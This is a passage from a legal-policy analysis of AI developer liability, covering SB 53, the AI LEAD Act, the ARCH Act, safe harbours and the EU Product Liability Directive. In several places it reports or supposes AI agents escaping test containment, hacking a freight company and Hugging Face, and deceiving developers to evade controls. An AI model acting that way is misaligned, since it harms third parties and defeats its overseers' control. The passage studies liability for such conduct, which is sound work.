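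The penalties are small compared with the cost of safety work. For a model that took $200 million of computation to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $20 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A company may file its reports to avoid a fine of that size, but it would not spend an extra $20 million on precautions. Most of the pressure for costlier precautions has to come from other sources, such as bad publicity, future regulation or lawsuits by victims.

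The reporting duty also has gaps. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agent that corrupted the freight company's bookings injured nobody, but the developer might still have to report the incident if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Otherwise California might never learn of the incident. Ziosi recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

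### What a breach is worth to a victim

Victims cannot sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but they can sue for negligence and point to the developer's breach of the statute. How much the breach helps their case depends on the state.

In California, breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. New York courts generally treat the breach of a specific duty in a state statute as negligence in itself. Illinois courts treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, but not conclusive proof.

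All three rules require the victim's injury to be of the kind the legislature wanted to prevent, and SB 53's focus on catastrophe makes that harder to show. The law defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose the freight company's developer had promised in its framework to have outsiders check the containment before every hacking test, and then skipped the check. The attorney general could seek a penalty, but the freight company might not get the presumption for its $4 million loss, because a court could hold that the legislature meant to prevent much larger disasters.

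The skipped check would still be good ordinary evidence, because the company had identified the danger, chosen a precaution and failed to take it. A jury can see why that matters without a statute. The disclosure laws force developers to put such commitments in writing, which probably helps plaintiffs more than the presumption does.

Incident reports will be harder for victims to use. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, so a victim would usually have to sue first and then demand them from the developer. The Illinois audits could be more valuable, because plaintiffs have trouble finding independent experts who know what happened inside a developer, and an auditor will have examined its practices before anyone had a stake in a lawsuit. A favourable audit would help the developer for the same reason.

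As with other safety statutes, compliance with SB 53 or the RAISE Act is not a complete defence.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53, and the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, fits AI agents badly. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors generally have to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. When an agent breaks out of a test, there may be nobody at the company who knew those facts. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring charges over such hacks under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thought a company could plead ignorance only the first time, because after several incidents it would know what its models can do.

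Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. Press accounts differ on what would make a developer liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that the bill would make AI firms liable for "reckless design". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness is harder to prove than a failure to set reasonable limits.

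The timing explains much of the discrepancy. Roll Call previewed the bill from Hawley's plans and his remarks at a hearing, where he spoke of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way". Accounts written after the announcement describe separate tests for the people who run agents and the companies that build them. According to Mills (2026), *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable for omitting reasonable safeguards when they knew, or should have known, what their system could do. A Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the same two tests.

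According to those accounts, the bill would hold developers to a standard very close to negligence, and its recklessness standard would apply to operators. The phrase "reckless design" therefore overstates what a prosecutor or victim would have to prove against a developer.

The freight company's developer was running its own agent, so both tests would apply to it. It plainly had reason to know of the agent's hacking ability because it was testing it, and the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Since it had taken every precaution that the leading companies take, it would probably win, as it would in an ordinary negligence case.

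The bill could also help the freight company recover losses that negligence law often doesn't cover. The 1986 act already lets victims of hacking sue for the cost of restoring their data and for revenue lost while their systems were down. But the act also bars civil suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A bill that makes developers liable for unreasonable safeguards would have to remove or narrow that bar, or victims might be unable to sue under it.

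葉 reports that developers would face criminal as well as civil liability, and that state attorneys general could also bring cases. Criminal law generally requires at least recklessness or gross negligence, so punishing mere carelessness would be unusual. Jurors might also hesitate to convict an engineer for choosing the wrong safeguard, even if they would readily make a company pay for repairs.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) says the bill was introduced, while Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators announced it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

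### The Trump America AI Act draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn has published a much broader proposal, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*. It would require every chatbot developer to exercise reasonable care in designing, developing and operating its product. The duty covers harms to users that the chatbot contributed to and the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

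The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, would write rules setting "minimum reasonable safeguards". The word "minimum" suggests that a developer could follow the rules and still breach its duty. The commission would enforce the duty in the same way as its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could also sue and recover damages for their residents, but the draft lets them sue a "covered platform", a term that neither this part nor the general definitions explain.

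This duty protects only users, so it would cover a teenager harmed by a chatbot but not the freight company, which never used the model.

Strangers might do better under a later part of the draft Trump America AI Act, which would create a federal claim against AI developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence, warranty and strict liability claims for losses including financial and psychological harm. The draft therefore rests only partly on reasonable care. The law firm also notes that it would leave state common law in place, so existing negligence claims would survive.

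Senator Blackburn released the proposal as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026, and it was still a draft on 22 April, according to her office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). It has not become law.

In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that also included a duty of care. The draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, however, none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

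### Safe harbours

Safe harbours are meant to address the complaint that reasonable care is too vague, because a developer learns what the standard required only from a jury, years after making the decision at issue. A safe harbour would set out the conditions for protection from liability in advance.

Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional newsletter and now works at OpenAI, set out the best-known plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. If an organisation ignored violations, the government could withdraw its licence, and the developers it had certified would need another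 certifier to keep their protection.

The protection would apply if a customer got around a model's safeguards to run a scam. It would not help the freight company's developer, because no customer was involved in that test. The plan therefore leaves negligence law in place for accidents in a developer's own operations.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill supported by the AI policy organisation Fathom, would have put a similar scheme into law, but it stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee. Ball's separate model bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combines transparency rules with a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. It is also meant to "clarify and reinforce" the common law as a way to hold AI companies accountable, so Ball sees a role for tort outside certification too.

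Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil claims when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use their models at work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities and limits, along with the main instructions that govern its behaviour, and keep both up to date. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools, NBC News reported.

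The bill, which has not become law, would keep the professional responsible to the client. That makes sense when the professional can catch the error, as a lawyer can by looking up a case that a model has cited. It works less well when a medical model makes a mistaken diagnosis that looks plausible to a competent doctor. The doctor is not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient's family recovers nothing, even if a reasonable developer would have found the flaw.

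The most far-reaching state proposal was Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in the spring of 2026. It would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage, if the developer published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. In effect, it would have lowered the standard for the largest accidents from negligence to recklessness for developers that published the reports. That July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, a frontier AI law that provides for audits.

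### Would a safe harbour turn care into a checklist?

Critics of safe harbours worry that a developer will meet the listed conditions and do no more. In the earlier safety-spending example, due care costs $40 million and leaves a 2% chance of a $1,000 million loss. Suppose a certificate requires only the first $20 million of precautions and gives full protection from liability. A developer that would have spent $40 million to avoid a negligence verdict now spends $20 million. The chance of the loss rises to 5%, and society's expected cost rises from $60 million to $70 million.

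Conditions that only require publishing documents are worse. If the paperwork costs $1 million and doesn't make the model safer, a fully protected developer would spend $1 million and leave the chance of harm at 10%. The exclusions for recklessness in the Lummis and Illinois bills would prevent that extreme, because a company that knew of such a risk and did nothing would very likely be found reckless. But the exclusions would not lead the company to spend the full $40 million.

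A checklist can also go out of date. Suppose researchers find a technique that costs $5 million and reduces the remaining risk from 2% to 0.5%. It avoids $15 million of expected loss, so a negligence court could require it as soon as a reasonable developer would have known about it. A developer with a certificate could ignore the technique until someone changed the certificate's conditions. While the certificate was valid, no jury could find that certified developers had been too slow to adopt the technique, as the tugboat case would otherwise allow.

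Supporters can reply that this argument compares a safe harbour with an ideal version of negligence. When courts are unpredictable, the developer in the earlier example spends only $20 million on precautions. It would accept a safe harbour that required the full $40 million in return for certainty, because it otherwise expects to pay $45 million. Clear conditions can therefore raise safety spending if they are strict enough.

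Certification standards can also change faster than case law. Ohio's cybersecurity law is a modest precedent. Since 2018, a business there has had a defence to tort claims over a data breach if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, the business has a year to catch up. Unlike a jury, an AI certifier could revise its tests every few months and inspect a developer's work in progress.

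The reply depends on who sets the conditions and what they have to gain. In Ball's plan, developers choose their certifier and presumably pay it, so certifiers could compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies did this before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for favourable ratings on mortgage securities. The threat of losing its licence would give a certifier a reason to be strict, but only if the government could recognise lax standards, and a government that could do that could nearly write the standards itself. Frontier AI also has no settled list of good practices like the one Ohio could borrow from cybersecurity.

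The law could avoid much of the trouble by giving certified developers a weaker protection than immunity: a presumption that they took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. The victim might show, for instance, that the company's own engineers had found a danger that the certifier's tests missed. This would leave careful developers with a good defence while giving any developer that knew its certificate was out of date a reason to do more. Developers would lose some of the certainty they want from a safe harbour, since they could not be sure of winning until a court had heard the evidence.

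## Which laws and bills would make developers pay whatever care they took?

No American law in force specifically makes frontier developers pay for harm regardless of the care they took. Several proposals would, and the European Union has adopted a strict product liability law that covers AI. Most of these measures require more than causation, usually a product defect or wrongful conduct by the AI model. The proposal that comes closest to liability based only on causing harm is a model bill for state legislatures, and it is aimed at catastrophes.

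| Measure | What the victim must show | Losses covered | Who pays | Limits and defences | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, section 101(d) | An unreasonably dangerous defect caused the harm | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Someone else's modification was the sole cause | In a Senate committee |
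| CLAIM Act | An AI agent caused the harm | Harm to third parties | Developers | Reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | A model took an unintended action against a third party | Harm to third parties | Developers | – | Outline of a forthcoming bill |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | The model did something that would be a tort if a human did it | Losses from that tort | Developers | A user or modifier intended or could have foreseen the conduct | Not enacted |
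| New Jersey A5607 | Use of a chatbot injured the user | Injury to users | Chatbot providers | Reasonable care is no defence | In an Assembly committee |
| ARCH Act | A frontier model caused a catastrophe | Catastrophic harm, above set thresholds | Frontier developers, jointly | For open weights, only foreseeable harm within five years | Model bill |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect caused the damage | Injury, and damage to private property and data | Manufacturers, including software developers | Nobody could have discovered the defect | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

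### The AI LEAD Act's two standards

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers in federal court. Section 101(d) would make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if they "exercised all possible care". People could also sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product, but design and warning claims would require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

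Suppose a user dies after a chatbot tells them to take two medicines that are lethal together, and no known training method would have prevented the answer. The family's design claim would probably fail. They would have to prove carelessness and point to a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define that term. If the court found the chatbot unreasonably dangerous, the family could win under section 101(d) without showing what the developer should have done differently.

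The bill does not define "unreasonably dangerous" either. The phrase comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, whose official comment uses the consumer-expectations test. The family has a good case under that test. But if a court instead weighed the design's risks against the cost of a safer one, it would bring back most of the negligence inquiry.

Developers would also argue that section 101(d) does not cover design, because if it did, nobody would need to prove carelessness and the bill's design rules would have no purpose. Claimants could reply that the section applies even if the developer took all possible care "in the design or distribution" of the product, which would make little sense if the section excluded design defects. The claimants have the better reading, but Congress could avoid years of litigation by settling the point in the text.

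Other parts of the bill would remove obstacles that plaintiffs face under existing law. It treats every AI system as a product, and it defines "design" to include the choice of training data, testing and any unexpected skills or behaviours, so a developer could not argue that it had discovered a dangerous tendency rather than designed it. In design claims, a court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Terms of service that waive the user's rights would be unenforceable.

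The bill would still do little for the freight company whose bookings an escaped agent corrupted. The section that creates the right to sue gives it to government attorneys, individuals and classes of individuals. Read literally, that leaves out companies, even though the bill's definition of harm includes financial injury and the heading of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The test in section 101(d) is also whether the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", but the developer was still testing the agent and had neither sold nor distributed it.

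Businesses that deploy a model would be liable as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. They might also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A deployer could then recover the money from the developer, though that right is worth little against a bankrupt company. The rule would help victims of companies like Character Technologies, provided a solvent business had deployed the model. It would also give deployers a reason to check a developer's finances or insist that it carry insurance.

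The bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. That could compensate people whom chatbots have already harmed, but it cannot change the precautions developers took at the time. Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and congress.wiki, an unofficial copy of federal legislation, lists it as S. 2937. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends. Durbin is retiring, so a new version would need another lead sponsor.

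Senator Blackburn's Trump America AI Act draft also combines strict liability with claims that depend on the care a developer took. Barnes & Thornburg describe it as moving AI regulation "toward a products liability framework".

### State bills on AI as a product

New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable even if they took all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

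Read literally, the bill would make a provider liable for harm whatever care it took, even if its chatbot had no defect. A provider might have to pay when a user burned a hand on the pan while following a good recipe from the chatbot. A court would probably still require a defect, since product liability has always required one and the bill treats chatbots as products.

Ross Barnes, who founded an AI consulting firm, told Giella, in defense of the approach, that a customer who gets bad advice doesn't care whether it came from a person or a model. That is a good argument for making someone answerable, but it doesn't support strict liability, because a human adviser who gives bad advice is ordinarily liable only for carelessness.

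The bill is based on a model bill by three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. Assembly members introduced it on 5 October 2026, and it went to the Appropriations Committee two weeks later. It protects only users, so it would not help non-users such as the freight company.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a product liability bill for states to copy (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective, so a developer could still win by showing that its model was not. In its summary, the institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies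 that cannot test or fix the underlying model.

### Bills about agents that harm strangers

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. Taken literally, that is strict liability, but the administration says existing law is enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Eastland it is unsettled whether the law requires AI companies to keep their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share the blame for the instructions they give.

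On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc writes that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm.

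The freight company is the sort of plaintiff Trahan has in mind. Under her approach, the company would not have to identify a precaution that the developer missed. Its negligence claim probably fails because it can't identify one.

Any rule of this kind has to address users who direct an agent to do harm, such as by ordering it to break into a competitor's network. If developers must pay for everything their agents do, they will be liable for their customers' crimes. If they must pay only when an agent goes beyond its instructions, courts will have to decide what a vague instruction such as "find out what our competitor is planning" allowed. The word "misconduct" in the title of the CLAIM Act suggests that liability would depend on whether the agent, rather than the company, was at fault.

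The SAFE AI Act, a planned House bill that its sponsors have published only in outline, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The rule would presumably cover the freight company's accident but not a user's deliberate attack. The word "unintended" does not settle the standard of care, because nearly all negligence cases concern unintended harm too. If the sponsors want developers to be liable even when they took reasonable care, they would have to state in the final text that reasonable care is no defence.

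Liability is a small part of that proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they would not pay to repair the freight company's systems. Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the outline on 19 November and were still asking experts to comment on the text. Jacobs described the proposal as a minimum, with states free to adopt stronger protections.

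Rhode Island's SB 358, which judges a model's conduct as if a human had done it, deals most fully with the user's role in causing harm. The developer is liable only if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. Foreseeability therefore still matters under the bill, but the test applies to the user and the modifying company rather than the developer.

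The foreseeability condition could make strict liability apply to fewer cases over time. The first user whose agent sends phishing emails has no reason to expect it. After a few years of news reports about cheating agents, a court may decide that any user who gives an agent money and a vague goal could have foreseen fraud. The victim would then have to sue the user, who may have no money, or prove that the developer was negligent. The condition could also spare a developer from strict liability when it runs the agent itself, as in the freight company's case. The developer is then also the user, and plainly could have foreseen hacking by an agent built to hack. Legislators could fix this by applying the condition only to users independent of the developer.

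### The ARCH Act

The most direct proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill from July 2026. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so a judge would not have to decide whether care can remove the risk or whether AI is too common to count as abnormally dangerous. Developers would be liable for all catastrophic harm caused by their frontier models, "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", and could not argue in their defense that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

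In its summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving negligence or a defect is impossible when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories, and that the public cannot trust these companies to take reasonable care. The first argument is better, because negligence law already makes a careless company pay if victims can prove it was careless.

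The bill covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run, though legislators could change that number. Harm is catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

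The bill is broader than its title suggests because deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. Suppose a chatbot with 400 million users contributes to one death a year for every 4 million users, or 100 deaths in total. Its developer would be strictly liable. A rival with an equally dangerous chatbot but only 40 million users would contribute to ten deaths and face only ordinary claims.

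The threshold also creates a sudden jump in liability. If damages are $10 million per death, a careful developer whose models have caused 99 deaths may owe nothing, but one more death could make it liable for $1 billion. The first 99 families would not know whether they had a strict liability claim until the hundredth death. Under the bill, they would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would have to show that its models had caused the other deaths too, which could take a great deal of evidence.

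The bill may also cover smaller harms. Section 5(a) declares frontier development abnormally dangerous within the meaning of the state's common law, without mentioning a threshold, and section 8 preserves all other common-law claims. The institute's summary is narrower, describing frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". The freight company could argue that the legislature has now classified the activity as abnormally dangerous, so the ordinary rule for blasting applies to its $4 million loss. The developer would answer that the thresholds would be pointless if every smaller claim were treated the same way. Legislators who want to confine the bill to catastrophes should add a sentence saying so.

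The bill makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable for the full amount of harm from a catastrophe. Each could seek contributions from the others according to their part in causing the harm. The chain includes the developer of a base model, any frontier developer that later fine-tuned it, and any developer whose model someone distilled, which means training a new model on its outputs. The bill does not require the first developer's consent, so an American company might have to pay for a catastrophe caused by a copycat. The company would avoid liability only if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could treat it as a proximate cause.

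Foreseeability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that releases weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the model or anything derived from it, but only for five years. If a developer released a model in January 2027 and criminals used a modified version to attack a power grid in 2031, it would be liable if the attack was reasonably foreseeable, but it would not be liable for the same attack in 2033. The five-year limit is a compromise, since the developer cannot recall the weights and the danger may grow as other people improve the model.

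A developer that keeps its weights private gets neither limit, even though harm from a stolen model could be as far outside the developer's control as harm from a released one. The bill has no exception for theft or for a user's crime.

The bill would exempt cloud providers, end users, universities and businesses that deploy the model, provided they are independent of the developer. The exemption covers only liability under the bill, so a careless deployer could still be sued for negligence. The bill would also void contracts that require other companies to cover a frontier developer's liability under it. Developers could still raise their prices, which is how they recover the cost in Tsoy's model when liability moves to them.

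The bill's main weakness is that it applies strict liability to the losses developers are least able to pay for and does not require insurance. In the earlier example, a developer with $500 million spent $40 million on safety under negligence but only $20 million under strict liability. The bill would work better for a developer worth many billions, or alongside the compulsory insurance that Weil proposes.

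### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, replacing one from 1985. The 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Products that reached the market before that date stay under the old rules, which did not mention software.

The directive counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its recitals name AI systems. The developer counts as the manufacturer. If another company builds a chatbot on a frontier model, that company is the manufacturer of the chatbot and the model's developer is the manufacturer of a component. Both can be liable for a defect in the model. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or its EU representative. Free and open-source software is exempt unless its supplier provides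 it as part of a commercial activity.

The recitals also state that information is not a product, which could complicate claims about chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could compare a chatbot's bad medical advice to that column. The patient would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice, which is the stronger argument when the software exists to give medical advice.

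The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product could foreseeably be used, whether it continues to learn, and its cybersecurity. The test is of the product, although a court deciding what safety people are entitled to expect may well consider what safer design was possible.

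The directive makes defects and causation easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

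The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving them because of technical complexity, but shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. By comparison, the AI LEAD Act permits but does not require an inference of defect, and Ramakrishnan's proposal for American negligence law would leave the inference to the jury.

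The directive covers a narrower range of losses than most of the American bills do. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, and only natural persons can claim. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify. If an AI agent deleted a family's photographs and a company's customer records, only the family could claim, for the cost of recovering the photographs.

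The freight company would have no claim under the directive because it is a company, the bookings were professional data, and the developer had not put the agent on the market.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the directive's development-risk defence, a developer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period starts at the product's release and lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that hosts its own model therefore cannot rely on what was unknown at launch if researchers found the flaw a month later, before the harm occurred.

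The defence is much harder to establish than reasonable care. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that the test is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge, whatever the industry's practice, provided that knowledge was accessible. The court's adviser gave the example of a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to know. Frontier AI research appears online within days, so few developers could argue that it was inaccessible. Choi thinks a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research, but under the directive a single accessible paper that revealed the defect could defeat the defence.

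The defence may also not cover a known danger that nobody can fix. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions in England. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of the period no test could identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton, applying English law based on the 1985 directive, held that the defence does not apply once the risk is known, even if nobody can detect the defect in the individual product.

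Courts in EU countries do not have to follow that judgment, but its reasoning applies well to AI. Developers know that chatbots invent facts and that users can get around safeguards, even if they cannot predict which question will produce a false answer. On Burton's reasoning, they could not use the defence for those failures, but they might for a new kind of failure that no researcher had anticipated.

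The directive therefore divides the residual risk between developers and victims. In the worked example, $20 million of expected loss remains after the developer takes due care. Suppose half comes from known flaws that nobody can yet fix, and half from flaws that nobody could have discovered. Victims bear the full $20 million under negligence, and the developer bears it under a rule like the ARCH Act's. Under the directive, the developer bears the $10 million from known flaws and victims bear the other $10 million, if courts treat all the flaws as defects and the directive covers the losses.

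Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify it in the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive. A government that removed it for AI would bring its law closer to full strict liability, but victims would still have to prove a defect, though the presumptions would help them.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

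In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, meant for people and losses that product liability leaves out. It would have helped victims, including companies, to bring fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output.

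If the freight company had shown that the developer skipped a legally required safeguard, a court would have presumed that the omission let the agent out unless the developer rebutted the presumption. A careful developer still would not have had to pay, so the proposal was a reform of negligence law rather than a strict liability law.

In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and compensation limited to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission instead proposed to review the need for strict liability five years after the new rules took effect.

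That review will not happen under the proposal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European freight company would now depend on its own country's law. German law would generally require it to prove fault. In addition to fault-based liability, French law makes people liable without fault for things in their custody, but it is unsettled whether that rule covers software.

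## Would strict liability discourage risk research, open models or useful products?

Strict liability could discourage risk research, open models and useful products, though in fewer cases than its critics suggest. It gives developers more reason to look for dangers than negligence does, as long as victims can trace harm to a model without the developer's help. It would stop some useful products whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them. It might even encourage riskier releases of open models, because harm from them is hard to trace.

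### Looking for dangers

A company that studies the risks of its product may be creating evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan points out that the research can show a jury that the company was diligent, but it can also help plaintiffs prove that the product causes harm and that managers knew. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods have the same reason to avoid this research, but regulators can order them to test and report. Frontier developers face far less pressure from regulators, although everyone else relies on them to discover dangers such as models that evade human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court fights over AI, with "a historic paper trail" for lawyers to use. A cautious company might respond to that prospect by keeping fewer records.

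Suppose a new model has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model would cause $100 million of expected harm. A $2 million study would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $30 million. On average, the study and any repair cost $5 million and avoid $10 million of harm, so the study is worth doing.

| Standard | Share of harm that victims can trace without the study | Developer's expected cost without the study | Developer's expected cost with the study and any repair | Does it do the study? |
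|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | $10m | $5m | Yes |
| Strict liability | 30% | $3m | $5m | No |
| Negligence, if courts expect such a study | 100% | $10m | $5m | Yes |
| Negligence, if courts do not expect it | 100% | $0 | $5m | No |

Not knowing about a flaw is a good defence under negligence unless a reasonable developer would have looked for it. Courts may expect standard tests, but probably not new kinds of research. Ignorance is no defence under strict liability, but a developer can still gain by leaving victims without evidence of causation. Ramakrishnan suspects that strict liability would make the problem worse overall, because evidence of causation would cost the company more. In this example, that is a serious worry only if victims can trace less than half of the harm themselves. A freight company can often trace an intruder through its own system logs, but a victim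 of bank fraud may never learn that the thief used AI.

Internal warnings could still hurt a developer in court under strict liability. Evidence that managers ignored a risk can lead to punitive damages, and juries are likely to award more for pain and suffering when a company has behaved badly. Legislators could abolish those awards, but they would lose a deterrent that ordinary damages often don't provide.

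Recent disclosures have been slow. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI disclosed further breaches only after more Reuters reporting. Anthropic told the relevant governments about its agent's visa applications and false murder tip months after the events, and Kahn writes that it seems to have found them only recently, while searching old logs. Fear of lawsuits may have played no part in either delay. Internal messages about the companies' legal advice would be better evidence, but they are usually confidential.

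### Privileges and reporting duties

Legislators could encourage risk research by barring plaintiffs from using it in court. Federal law already does this in a few fields. A 2005 statute protects the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, and another law stops accident victims from using data that states collect for certain federal road-safety programmes. Judges have been less willing to create such protections. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to shield a cruise line's routine safety reviews from an injured crew member. The court said that companies have plenty of other reasons to carry out reviews, including a wish to avoid lawsuits.

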